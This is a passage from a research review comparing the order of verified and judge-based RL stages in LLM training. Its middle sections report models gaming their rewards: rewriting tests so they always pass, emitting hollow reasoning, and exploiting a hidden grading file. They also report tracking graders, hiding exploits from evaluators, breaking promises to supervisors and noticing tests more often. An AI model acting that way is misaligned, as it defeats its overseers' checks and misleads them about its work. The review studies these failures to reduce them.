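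The experiments also don't establish an error rate at which judged training fails. They do show that an inexpensive judge can be good enough. Gemma 4 26B delivered 95% of the improvement available from the best judge tested, with estimated grading costs 98.8% below those of the frontier models. But the researchers picked Gemma after seeing the results, and they never trained a policy with the frontier judges. They also didn't test whether policies exploited any judge.

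### Correct answers without useful reasoning

In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe training a cybersecurity model for Cisco. They wanted the model to explain its reasoning before each answer so that security analysts could check how it reached its conclusion. The training included security, maths and instruction-following tasks, with five responses per prompt and a pass-or-fail reward.

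The checker evaluated only the final answer, and the policy learned to give correct answers with empty or meaningless reasoning. In one example, the reasoning for every prompt consisted of the word "No". Sometimes the policy left out the reasoning section. A KL penalty against the model from before this stage did not prevent these behaviors.

Yang and colleagues add that, all else being equal, GRPO's loss favours short responses. The original version averages over the tokens in each response, so a token in a correct 10-token response has 100 times the weight of a token in a correct 1,000-token response. Once the reasoning contributed nothing to the reward, this weighting was enough to push the policy towards dropping it.

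A format penalty fixed the problem. A program checked that the reasoning section was present and that its contents were neither too short nor too repetitive. This penalty is itself a verifiable reward, but varied text of reasonable length can pass the check even if it has no bearing on the answer. A judge could assess whether the reasoning supports the answer, so a developer might want a judged reward here during the verified stage.

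Reasoning that looks substantial can also rely on a shortcut. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* examines two scheduling and sequence problems, each with a single best solution that a program can verify. Training improved the scores, but often by reinforcing superficial heuristics instead of new ways of reasoning. An answer checker cannot distinguish a sound method from a heuristic that gives the right answer on the training problems.

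### Exploiting tests in code

Code offers more opportunities for cheating because the policy's output runs on a computer and may be able to access the tests. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, permission to rewrite the function that tested their code, but never suggested doing so. For each problem, a response earned a reward of 0.5 for code that compiled and a further 3 for passing every test.

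Both models rewrote the tests from the start, but at first their own solutions failed the new tests. After about ten steps they stopped doing this and tried to solve the problems. Most of the problems were too hard for them, and from about step 25 they rewrote the tests again, replacing them with statements that printed a message and always passed. Cheating dominated the rest of training. The same pattern appeared with all five random seeds.

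Wu and Tang show that whether and when models resumed cheating depended on how much reward they earned from honest solutions. Phi-4-mini kept solving easier problems and never resumed cheating on them, while Llama, which solved fewer, did. When they limited the number of correct solutions that could contribute to each update, both models resumed cheating sooner, and tighter limits shortened the delay further.

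Write access to the tests is artificial, as Wu and Tang acknowledge, and a developer would normally remove it. Their finding about scarce rewards is more widely relevant. If the verifiable stage comes first, the policy trains against the checker when the policy is weakest and honest successes are rarest. A weak policy may also be less able to find a subtle exploit, but that helps little if an easy one exists. Starting with problems the policy can often solve should reduce the risk that it learns to exploit the checker.

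Similar exploits occur in full-scale training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, during training, found a hidden grading file and inserted an irrelevant piece of code because the file checked for it. The paper also cites an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would face. NVIDIA's developers encountered a milder form of the problem with instruction checkers in Nemotron-Cascade.

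A common response is to add a monitor that reduces the reward when it detects cheating. If the monitor is an LLM judge, the verified stage becomes partly judge-based and acquires a judge's weaknesses. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that such penalties can teach a policy to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect, so a monitor that works early in training may miss most cheating later.

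Their alternative does not change the reward. When the monitor flags a response, training changes only a separate set of parameters, which the developers delete after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, deleting these parameters also prevented exploits that the monitor had missed, and the models still learned the intended task.

### Learning what the grader wants

Besides particular tricks, a policy may learn a general habit of working out what will be rewarded and acting on it, which researchers call reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking with two examples. A program that steers a game boat in circles to collect points is hacking its reward, but it isn't reward-seeking because it has no concept of reward. A language model that could cheat on a test, and refrains only because a grader would probably notice,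 is reward-seeking without hacking.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect, since a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, according to which OpenAI's grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed the preferences. Reward-seeking then shows up as a gap between the copies:

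log-odds of a style when the grader prefers it − log-odds when the other party prefers it

The documents had to describe both parties' preferences. In preliminary tests where they described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that the others shared it, so a change in style could have been an attempt to please any of them.

The researchers checked the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every test. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four coding evaluations. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader.

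They then applied it to four checkpoints from one o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint they trained 36 copies, covering three choices of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party the grader was paired with. Gaps between the other parties changed less, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints just learned the documents better. The growth was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

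Another experiment tested the model's honesty by having it promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
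|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the main effect was the drop to 9% when it believed honesty would earn reward. This drop shows that the model could keep its promise. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, had similar results.

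Learning to exploit a reward seems to strengthen this habit. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to hack rewards. Its average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the average shift was 15 points with this training and 2 without it.

It is less clear whether verifiable rewards in particular cause the trend. Højmark and colleagues attribute it to reinforcement learning on outcomes, and note that tracking the grader helps a model score well under almost any reward. Judged training could therefore have the same effect. The trend may also depend on the model or the scale of training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before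 and after its RLVR stage.

*Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of Olmo 3* did find a related change in how often the model remarked that it was being tested, measured on five safety benchmarks. The rate was about 1% in pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning raised it substantially, DPO on preference pairs lowered it, and RLVR raised it again. About three more weeks of RLVR roughly doubled it. This doesn't contradict vigji's result, because noticing a test is different from changing one's behaviour to suit the grader. But it does suggest that one stage can strengthen such habits and another can weaken them, in which case the last stage would matter most.

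### Varied training and unrewarded traits

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, December 2026) introduced a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

Suppose a policy trains for 10,000 updates on 100 kinds of task, each with its own loophole. Training can reinforce any one loophole in about 100 updates, but it can reinforce the habit of working out what the grader rewards in all 10,000. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to the same hypothesis. There, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if training is diverse enough. The boundary between runs where it dominates and runs where it doesn't is close to a straight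 line on logarithmic axes, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires diversity to increase by a roughly constant factor.

This may be a drawback of mixed training, which exposes the policy to many tasks and graders at once. But a series of narrow stages may cover just as many tasks in total, and the prediction concerns variety, not order. It leaves open whether a habit learned across several stages spreads as easily as one learned in a mixture.

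Verified training can also spread traits that have no effect on the reward. In one experiment, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used GRPO to train a very simple policy on a reward that depended only on the quality of its choices. A trait that the reward ignored became more common if it was positively correlated with quality and less common if negatively correlated. If none of the available choices had the trait, it could not spread.

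A maths checker could make responses sound more confident without measuring tone, if the policy's confident solutions are more often correct. A policy may therefore leave a verified stage with stylistic habits that nobody chose. A later judged stage could correct these habits, or strengthen them if the judge also rewards them.

### Entering a judged stage after verified training

If verified training does make a policy more reward-seeking, the policy will be better at exploiting the judge in the next stage. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, policies found a planted bias only after producing the favoured feature by chance, and they never found the biases that favoured the rarest features. A policy that reasons about its judge could try such features deliberately. For example, it might use bold text based on prior knowledge that LLM judges tend to favour it. That would weaken the protection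 suggested by Shang and colleagues' theorem, which relies on the policy very rarely producing the responses that a judge misjudges.

Developers often use judges to teach safety and honesty late in training. Højmark and colleagues argue that a reward-seeking model may learn from this only what graders reward in particular situations, without changing its underlying preferences. They cite earlier work in which training against deceptive behaviour generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. This favours starting safety and honesty training before reward-seeking develops, although a long verified stage afterwards might still encourage reward-seeking.

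Both concerns depend on the habit carrying over from one kind of grader to another, which may not happen. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to depend on context, so that a model trained on code would think about graders mainly when writing code. They measured checkpoints from a single run with no judged stage after it, and Apollo Research's prediction does not cover that sequence either. A direct test would be to train two policies against the same flawed judge, one of them after a long verified stage, and compare how soon each begins to exploit it.

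## Controlled comparisons of stage order

The most direct test of the verified-first argument is to train the same model in both orders and compare the results. Few experiments do this with both verifiable and judge-based rewards. Apart from some order trials that NVIDIA ran while developing Nemotron-Cascade, the main ones are in Huawei's *Omni-Thinker*, which recommends putting verifiable rewards first, and Cai, Liang and colleagues' *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026), which recommends the reverse.

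### Choosing an order by backward transfer

*Omni-Thinker* used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four tasks: maths, coding, general knowledge and creative writing. Programs scored the responses for the first three. For creative writing, GPT-4.1-mini compared each response with a reference response, and the policy received a reward of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

To choose an order, the researchers measured backward transfer, the effect that training on one task has on accuracy at another. For training on task i and testing on task j, it is

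log(accuracy on j after training on i) − log(accuracy on j before training)

The paper's formula has task i in both places. This is evidently a misprint, because the method requires the effect on the other task, j. A negative value means that training on i harms j.

The researchers measured these effects once, from the original model. They assumed that the effects stay constant throughout a sequence, and that a full stage on a task produces the same accuracy on that task whatever came before. These assumptions let them predict the results of all 24 possible orders without running them.

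Take just the questions and the writing. Training on questions alone raised question accuracy from 41.5% to 51.3%, but it lowered the writing score from 74.2 to 63.0, a backward transfer of −0.16. Training on writing alone raised the writing score to 78.3 and moved question accuracy only from 41.5% to 42.0%, a backward transfer of +0.01. The predictions for the two orders are:

| Order | Questions | Writing |
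|---|---|---|
| Questions, then writing | 51.3 × 42.0 / 41.5 = 51.9 | 78.3 |
| Writing, then questions | 51.3 | 78.3 × 63.0 / 74.2 = 66.5 |

Questions should therefore come before writing, since training on questions damages writing but training on writing does not harm question answering. For all four tasks, the researchers' rule gave the order code, maths, questions, writing. They expected the reverse order to do worst.

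One experiment compared training in the chosen order with mixed training on the same data. The writing score is a win rate against GPT-4's responses, and the other scores are average accuracies.

| Task | Starting model | Trained on this task only | Mixed training | Chosen order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 55.5 | 56.9 | 54.8 | 60.4 |
| Questions | 41.5 | 51.3 | 48.8 | 52.2 |
| Code | 29.6 | 36.1 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
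| Writing | 74.2 | 78.3 | 83.0 | 84.2 |

The chosen order scored higher than mixed training on every task, but some of the gaps are less reliable than they look. The writing scores differ by 1.2 points, which is less than the uncertainty of about 2 points that the paper gives for writing scores in other orders. More than half of the gap in maths comes from one small competition set, AMC23, on which the chosen order scored 70.0 and mixed training scored 51.0. Without AMC23, the maths averages are 58.5 and 55.5.

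These results show that a well-chosen sequence can outperform a mixture. Two other orders that the researchers ran give better evidence on whether the judged task has to come last.

| Order | Code | Questions | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, maths, questions, writing | 35.4 | 52.2 | 84.2 |
| Questions, maths, code, writing | 31.6 | 39.0 | 79 |
| Questions, writing, code, maths | 31.9 | 36.3 | 82 |

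The top two orders both end with writing, the judged task, and differ only in the order of the three automatically checked tasks, yet their question scores differ by 13 points. Between the bottom two orders, writing moves from last place to second. Question accuracy drops by less than 3 points, code hardly changes, and writing improves slightly, if anything. The researchers had predicted a writing score of 73.1 for the bottom order, but the actual score was far higher, even though two verified stages followed writing.

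The case for leaving writing until last also depends on whether backward transfer is measured on test or validation data. On the test data, the six orders that end with writing have an average predicted improvement of about 9% over the starting model, compared with 2% for the six that begin with it. On the validation data, both groups average about 27%, and the order with the highest predicted improvement puts writing second, ahead of maths and questions. The researchers rejected that order because of their findings about entropy.

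### Maths and chat in both orders

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on maths and chat, starting from the base models without supervised fine-tuning. A program checked answers to about 8,500 maths problems, and a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters scored responses to about 7,500 chat prompts. Every arrangement in the table used two passes through the data for each subject it included, so the two orders involved the same amount of training.

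| Training | Qwen, maths | Qwen, chat | Llama, maths | Llama, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths only | 61.3 | 3.3 | – | – |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Maths, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Chat, then maths | 60.4 | 41.0 | 36.0 | −0.1 |
| Mixed, half and half | 58.9 | 38.0 | 34.1 | 23.4 |
| Mixed, with gradient surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 | 33.5 | 32.8 |

The chat column averages three LLM-judged tests. Scores on one of them, WildBench, range from −100 to 100, so the average can be negative.

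On Qwen, both orders produced a lower final chat score than chat training alone. When chat came first, the maths stage that followed reduced the chat score from 47.9 to 41.0. When maths came first, the chat stage lowered the maths score by only 1.3 points, but the chat score reached only 38.3, which is 9.6 points lower than with chat training alone. Cai and colleagues use the term rigidity for this second effect, in which an earlier stage limits what the policy can learn in a later one. The equivalent shortfall in maths after a chat stage was only 0.9 points. They recommend training on chat first because the chat score dropped more when chat came second.

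However, the difference between the orders is small and depends on one test, AlpacaEval, where the policy trained on chat first scored 46.8 and the policy trained on maths first scored 35.4. The two were level on WildBench, and the maths-first policy scored higher on creative writing (43.9 to 40.1).

The ranking reversed on Llama. A final maths stage destroyed the policy's chat ability, while training on maths first gave a slightly higher chat score than chat training alone, with no sign of rigidity. Averaged over all of the paper's tests, including instruction following and general knowledge, Llama scored 27.9 with maths first and 21.5 with chat first, while Qwen scored 39.7 and 42.0. The advice to put chat first therefore fits only Qwen, where the 2.3-point gain is smaller than the 6.4-point gain from putting maths first on Llama.

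The length of each stage mattered about as much as the order. On Qwen, Cai and colleagues doubled the chat stage and followed it with the usual maths stage. The resulting policy scored 61.6 on maths and 47.2 on chat, close to the best single-subject policies on both. When they doubled the maths stage as well, chat fell to 40.3 and maths fell slightly to 60.0. Keeping the final stage short therefore helped even when its rewards came from a checker, whereas earlier arguments for a short final stage were about the danger of exploiting a judge.

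The design of the maths reward also affects whether maths skills survive a later chat stage. In preliminary runs that rewarded only correct answers, maths scores were high at the end of the first stage but dropped sharply during chat training. Cai and colleagues then also required the policy to put its reasoning and its response between the right markers, in the right order, to earn the reward. Maths scores were lower at first but kept rising through the chat stage. Some of the apparent forgetting may therefore be a change in how the policy formats its answers.

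The same explanation may apply to the strangest result in the paper. Cai and colleagues added a third stage on instruction following, with constraints that a program checks. Qwen scored 59.9 on maths after training on chat, then maths, then instruction following, but 0.9 when the first two stages were swapped. Training on word limits and required phrases is unlikely to remove almost all of a policy's ability in arithmetic and algebra. It seems more likely that the policy stopped giving answers in a form the test could parse, although the paper does not investigate this.

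Mixed training did not reliably beat the better order. With two subjects, its overall average fell between those of the two orders on both models. With three subjects on Qwen, it averaged 44.6, compared with 40.3 for the better of the two sequences. A mixture with 90% maths still did worse on maths than training on maths alone, so changing the proportions did not remove the conflict. Qwen's chat score after mixed training was 38.0 with two subjects and 49.3 with three. This difference is much bigger than the one between the two orders, and it suggests how much results can vary between runs.

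Much of the difficulty with mixing comes from conflicting updates. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the maths prompts produce an update of (2, 1) while the chat prompts produce (−1, 1). These updates conflict because their dot product, −1, is negative. Gradient surgery removes from each update the part that opposes the other, which leaves (1.5, 1.5) and (−0.6, 1.2). The combined update changes from (1, 2) to (0.9, 2.7), which is better for both maths and chat.

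Cai and colleagues apply this correction separately to each component of the network, because conflicts are strong in some components and almost absent in others. The resulting policies had the best overall averages on both models, 44.9 on Qwen and 30.2 on Llama. On Qwen, the chat score was higher than after training on chat alone for the same number of passes. If this holds at larger scale, developers could largely avoid choosing an order by training on a mixture and correcting its conflicts.

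### Entropy as an explanation

Both studies use entropy to explain their results. In *Omni-Thinker*, training on maths or code lowered the policy's entropy on all four tasks, and training on writing raised it. The change depended more on the training task than on the task used to measure entropy. Cai and colleagues likewise found that entropy usually fell during maths training and rose during chat training. However, the two studies disagree about whether the next stage benefits from high or low entropy.

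Cai and colleagues consider high entropy an advantage because it helps the policy explore. After a maths stage, Qwen's entropy on chat prompts was lower than in ordinary chat training. They argue that the policy then tried too narrow a range of responses to find the best ones. They recommend starting with subjects that keep entropy high.

*Omni-Thinker* compares entropy to temperature, a sampling setting that sharpens or flattens the policy's probabilities. If two possible tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 1.2 changes them to 76% and 24%, and a temperature of 0.1 makes the first token practically certain. The researchers suggest that each training stage shifts the policy's built-in temperature for every task, even unrelated ones. Training on writing first would then make the policy too erratic for maths and code, which need exact answers, while training on maths and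 code first would make it steadier before the writing stage.

They tested this by changing the temperature in training on a single task, to imitate the effect of an earlier stage. In training on questions, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 reduced accuracy from 51.4% to 13.9%. In training on writing, lowering it to 0.1 raised the score from 78.3 to 82.5, most of the way to the full sequence's 84.2.

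These tests fit the explanation, but they only roughly imitate the effect of an earlier stage. They kept the higher temperature throughout training, whereas a policy that starts a stage with high entropy can lose that entropy during training. They also damaged question scores far more than any sequence for which the paper reports those scores, the lowest of which was 36.3%. The writing result is a problem for the exploration argument, because responses sampled at a temperature of 0.1 should have little variety for the policy to learn from.

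The disagreement may come from the starting models. Cai and colleagues trained base models, which had to learn how to hold a conversation during reinforcement learning and so needed to try many kinds of response. The Huawei researchers started with a model that already won 74.2% of its writing comparisons, so it had less need to explore and could gain more from producing its good responses consistently.

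The kind of task probably matters too. Suppose a correct solution takes 1,000 tokens and one wrong token ruins it. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, 37% of solutions succeed, and if the chance is 0.3%, only 5% do. An odd choice of word does less damage to a story. High entropy would then harm a stage on exact answers more than one on story writing, as in the temperature test on questions. Cai and colleagues credit the higher entropy after chat training with helping maths, but maths after chat still scored slightly lower than maths alone, so their results don't contradict this explanation.

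Neither account explains all the results. On Llama, training on a low-entropy subject first did no visible harm to chat. Entropy fell during judged training in the story-writing experiments by Motwani and colleagues, so such training does not always raise it. If entropy does cause the order effects, a developer could control it more directly by adjusting the sampling temperature at the start of a stage or adding a small reward for entropy, and keep whichever order suits other purposes.

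### Order effects when a program checks everything

If order matters because judges are less reliable than checkers, it should matter much less when every stage has a checker. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a control for this in *When Domains Interact*, although they designed their experiments for another purpose. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on maths, multiple-choice science questions, logic problems about truth-tellers and liars, and puzzles, with 5,000 training problems per subject. Automatic checkers gave all the rewards.

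The order of the stages mattered a great deal. A policy that trained on maths and then science scored 83.3% on maths and 40.8% on science, slightly more in each case than a policy that trained on that subject alone. A policy that trained in the reverse order scored 77.8% on maths and 25.4% on science, which is 5.5 and 15.4 points lower. In the Qwen experiment by Cai and colleagues, where one stage used a judge-based reward, reversing the stages changed maths by 0.4 points and chat by 2.7.

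Yang and colleagues also ran all six orders of maths, science and logic.

| Order | Maths | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, maths, science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 69.3 |
| Maths, logic, science | 82.6 | 35.9 | 83.0 | 67.1 |
| Maths, science, logic | 82.8 | 38.0 | 75.9 | 65.6 |
| Logic, science, maths | 77.0 | 29.3 | 81.7 | 62.7 |
| Science, logic, maths | 78.0 | 30.4 | 76.2 | 61.5 |
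| Science, maths, logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |
| Mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |

All three orders with maths before science did better on average than the three with science before maths. The same was true when puzzles replaced logic. Mixed training had the best average in both sets, though it was not the best for maths.

The lowest logic score, 63.8%, came from an order that ended with logic, whereas training on logic alone gave 88.1%. This goes against the intuition that the last stage has the strongest influence. It looks like the rigidity that Cai and colleagues saw when chat training followed maths training, but none of the stages here used a judge-based reward.

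Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain these effects, but answer format may be part of the cause. Before training, the model scored about 10% on the four-option science test, where blind guessing would give 25%, so much of the early improvement must have come from learning to give an answer the program could read. A later maths stage, which rewards a different form of answer, could undo some of that learning. If so, a developer could reduce the order effects on this model by teaching it every answer format before reinforcement learning begins.

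*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) gives this idea some support. It used the same base model, but first fine-tuned it on 14 million examples covering maths, science, code, chat and tool use. It then applied reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards in five domains: maths, coding, science, instruction following and tool use. It compared training one model on a mix of all five domains with training five specialists and merging them. It did not train on the domains one after another, so the experiment measures interference between domains but not the effect of their order.

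Mixed training caused little interference. The maths specialist scored 77.7% on the 2024 AIME, and the mixed policy scored 81.2%. Science training alone raised the score on the same test from 56.0% to 64.7%. Over nine benchmarks, the mixed policy averaged 61.2 and the best combination of specialists averaged 61.6, while mixed training needed 58% of the computing time. Some interference remained on individual problems. Mixed training lowered accuracy on one 2025 AIME problem from 81% to 58%, though it raised accuracy on another from 5% to 55%.

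One drawback of mixed training was that it made the model worse at judging reasoning, which matters for later judged stages. The researchers asked each model whether a written chain of reasoning was good enough to support a correct answer. The model before reinforcement learning averaged 83.3, the specialists between 77.0 and 91.1, and the mixed policy only 58.1. A developer who plans to use a copy of the policy as its own judge, as Motwani and colleagues did, might therefore want to make the copy before a mixed verified stage.

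Order seems to matter very little when the subject stays the same. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on synthetic arithmetic and logic problems whose difficulty they could set exactly. They compared random order with several schedules, including easy to hard and hard to easy, and tested the models on problems harder than any in training. No schedule was consistently better with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning. On the longest chains of arithmetic, for example, GRPO raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 3% to 27% when the training problems were in random order and to 28% when they were in order of difficulty.

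Mordig and colleagues note that order could still affect how quickly a model learns, and that larger models or natural problems might behave differently. But their result makes it less likely that order matters in itself. The large effects appear when a stage changes the subject matter, and with it the answer format and the skills the policy needs.

Training on one subject first can also prepare a policy for training on a mixture of subjects. In *Reasoning Curriculum* (Pang, Kong and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3-4B averaged 61.3 across six domains when it trained on maths alone before training on all six together, and 57.7 without the maths stage. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 51.5 with the maths stage and 47.0 without it. The maths stage lowered scores on code and on predicting what programs do, but the mixed stage then raised them above their level before the maths stage.

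That comparison doesn't isolate order either, because removing the maths stage also removed some training. Pang and colleagues did not try a mixed stage followed by maths. Their Llama recipe also complicates the null result on difficulty, since they found training more stable when the maths stage moved from medium problems to hard ones. Programs computed nearly all of their rewards, except on a set of science and general questions, where a language model compared the policy's answer with a reference.

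### Separating the reward from the subject

In both studies that compare verified and judged stages, the reward and the subject change together.

| Prompts | Reward from a program | Reward from a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, code, factual questions | Both studies | Neither study |
| Chat, creative writing | Neither study | Both studies |

In Cai and colleagues' experiments, one stage uses a checker for maths and the other uses a reward model for conversation, so any effect of swapping the stages could come from the type of reward or from the subject. The experiments with automatic rewards suggest that the subject alone can produce effects at least as large as those these studies found. The type of reward may still matter, but these comparisons can't measure its effect separately. Experiments that mix the two kinds of reward have the same limitation. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement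 Learning for LLMs* (2025) compares training on each kind of reward with training on both, but it also uses verifiable rewards for maths and a reward model for other prompts.

The two studies also did not test the main reason for the verified-first order, which is that policies learn to exploit judges. They measured forgetting, rigidity and changes in entropy, all of which can occur with a perfect reward, but not whether a policy exploited its judge sooner or more severely in one order than in the other. Their chat and writing scores come from LLM judges, so some of the differences between orders could reflect how well the policies learned to get high scores from judges in general.

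Several experiments hold the prompts fixed and change only the source of the reward. Whitehouse and colleagues' trained judge did slightly better than a rule-based checker on easily checked maths problems, while the weaker judge in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* did much worse than real unit tests. Together, the two studies suggest that the quality of the judge matters more than whether the reward comes from a program or a model.

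Liu and colleagues also kept the prompts the same and changed the judge, as did *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, which kept the rubrics the same too. The latter paper did not trace particular errors to particular results, which one would need to do to predict how a judge's faults carry over into a later stage.

*Where and What to Reward?* comes closest to separating the effect of the prompts from that of the reward type. It found that a checker brought only limited gains on open-ended tasks regardless of the prompts, which suggests that the reward type has some effect of its own. But all of these experiments used one reward throughout each run, so none of them shows what happens when the reward changes partway.

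Egashira and colleagues trained on a single subject and alternated the reward between a flawed checker and a perfect one. They found that a bad habit can persist through some training on a better reward. But both rewards were automatic checks, and the researchers switched between them every few steps instead of training in long stages.

Whitehouse and colleagues' set-up could be extended to test order directly. One policy would train on a set of maths problems with the checker, then on a similar set with a judge that sees no reference answers. A second would train in the reverse order, and two more would each keep one of the rewards throughout. Competition problems with known answers would measure accuracy without a judge, and token counts would show whether the policies had learned to pad their answers. If the gap between the two orders disappeared when both stages used maths, subject matter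 would be a likelier cause of the effects in the existing studies than reward order. If the policy trained with the judge first remained less accurate, that would be evidence for putting the verifiable stage first.

The same experiment is harder to run on chat, because no program can check whether advice or a story is good. A researcher could add checkable constraints to chat prompts, but Pyatkin et al. and Yoon et al. found that policies then satisfy the constraints at the expense of response quality. The two stages would reward different things, so the comparison again could not separate the effect of the reward's source from the effect of what it measures.

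## Training reports that put verifiable rewards first

The developers of several well-known open models of 2025 trained them on tasks with verifiable answers before general ones, and published reports on the process. These models have hundreds of billions of parameters and were put into use, whereas the controlled comparisons of order used models with 8 billion or fewer. But a report usually describes one run in one order, partly because runs are expensive, so it can show that a recipe works but not that another would have worked less well. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, puts the full reinforcement learning run at three weeks on 512 GPUs, or about $535,000 in rental fees.

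Developers also change several things between stages, including the prompts, rewards and fine-tuning data, so even scores taken after every stage rarely isolate the effect of any one change. These scores are still useful, as are the developers' accounts of what went wrong.

### Reasons for starting with checked tasks

DeepSeek's reasons are the closest to the argument for putting verifiable rewards first. Before R1, the company trained R1-Zero with rewards only from programs that checked its answers and format. Over 10,400 steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers did not use reward models for reasoning tasks because policies tend to exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes compute and complicates the process. However, R1-Zero mixed English with Chinese and was weak at writing, so R1 needed other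 data and rewards.

*GLM-4.5* (2025), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, also cites precise rewards as an advantage of checked tasks, and says this reliability made it possible to scale up training on agent tasks. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, goes further and states that well-designed rules prevent problems such as reward hacking. This claim is too strong, because models have readily learned to rewrite tests and to satisfy constraints at the expense of the answer.

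These developers chose this order not only for reliability, so their agreement is weaker support for the reliability argument than it first appears. The Qwen team divided training by the kind of response it wanted. The first two stages teach the model to reason at length, and the next two add the ability to answer without doing so. MiniMax was mainly concerned about forgetting, so it started with tasks that have verifiable rewards and added general ones gradually to keep the policy improving at maths and code.

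*GLM-4.5* directly addresses reliability in its choice of hard maths problems, which the developers took only from a pool with verified answers to keep noise out of the reward. In experiments on a smaller model, they trained first on problems of moderate difficulty, then on the hard ones, which the model never solved in eight attempts but did solve at least once in 512. Accuracy on the AIME kept rising after the switch, while a model that stayed on moderate problems levelled off.

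A checker that is reliable enough for the start of a verified stage may be too noisy for the hardest problems at the end. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the policy solves a problem half the time, about 99% of the accepted responses will be correct. If the policy solves it only 0.5% of the time, about two-thirds of the accepted responses will be wrong.

### A short judged phase in DeepSeek-R1

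R1's developers alternated between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned a base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then ran a first reinforcement learning stage with rule-based rewards. To discourage mixed languages, they included in the reward the proportion of words in the target language, which a program can calculate. They then used the resulting policy to generate solutions, kept about 600,000 correct ones, and added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks. They fine-tuned the original base model on this combined set, so the first reinforcement learning stage influenced R1 only through the solutions it had produced.

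The second reinforcement learning stage lasted 1,700 steps. For the first 1,300, the policy trained only on maths, code and logic problems with rule-based rewards. The last 400 steps added general prompts, with reward models for helpfulness and safety. The developers kept this phase short because they found that longer training on preference rewards could lead to reward hacking.

A plot in the report's supplement shows that as training continued, the helpfulness reward rose while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell. Test cases determine whether a Codeforces solution is correct, so the fall cannot come from a biased judge scoring the solutions. The developers attribute it to systematic errors in the helpfulness reward model. They had already tried to limit that model's length bias by making the preferred and rejected responses in its training data similar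 in length, and they had it score only the final answer, not the reasoning before it.

The plot is better evidence of damage to coding skill than of reward hacking. Even a faultless helpfulness reward might have reduced the policy's coding skill, if training on chat changed behavior that is useful for solving programming problems. Distinguishing the two explanations would have required an independent measure of helpfulness, such as human ratings of the same responses. Either explanation supports keeping the judge-based phase short, as do the over-optimization curves from Gao and colleagues.

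*DeepSeek-R1* also gives scores for each step of the process.

| Test | After first fine-tuning | After first RL stage | After second fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IFEval | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
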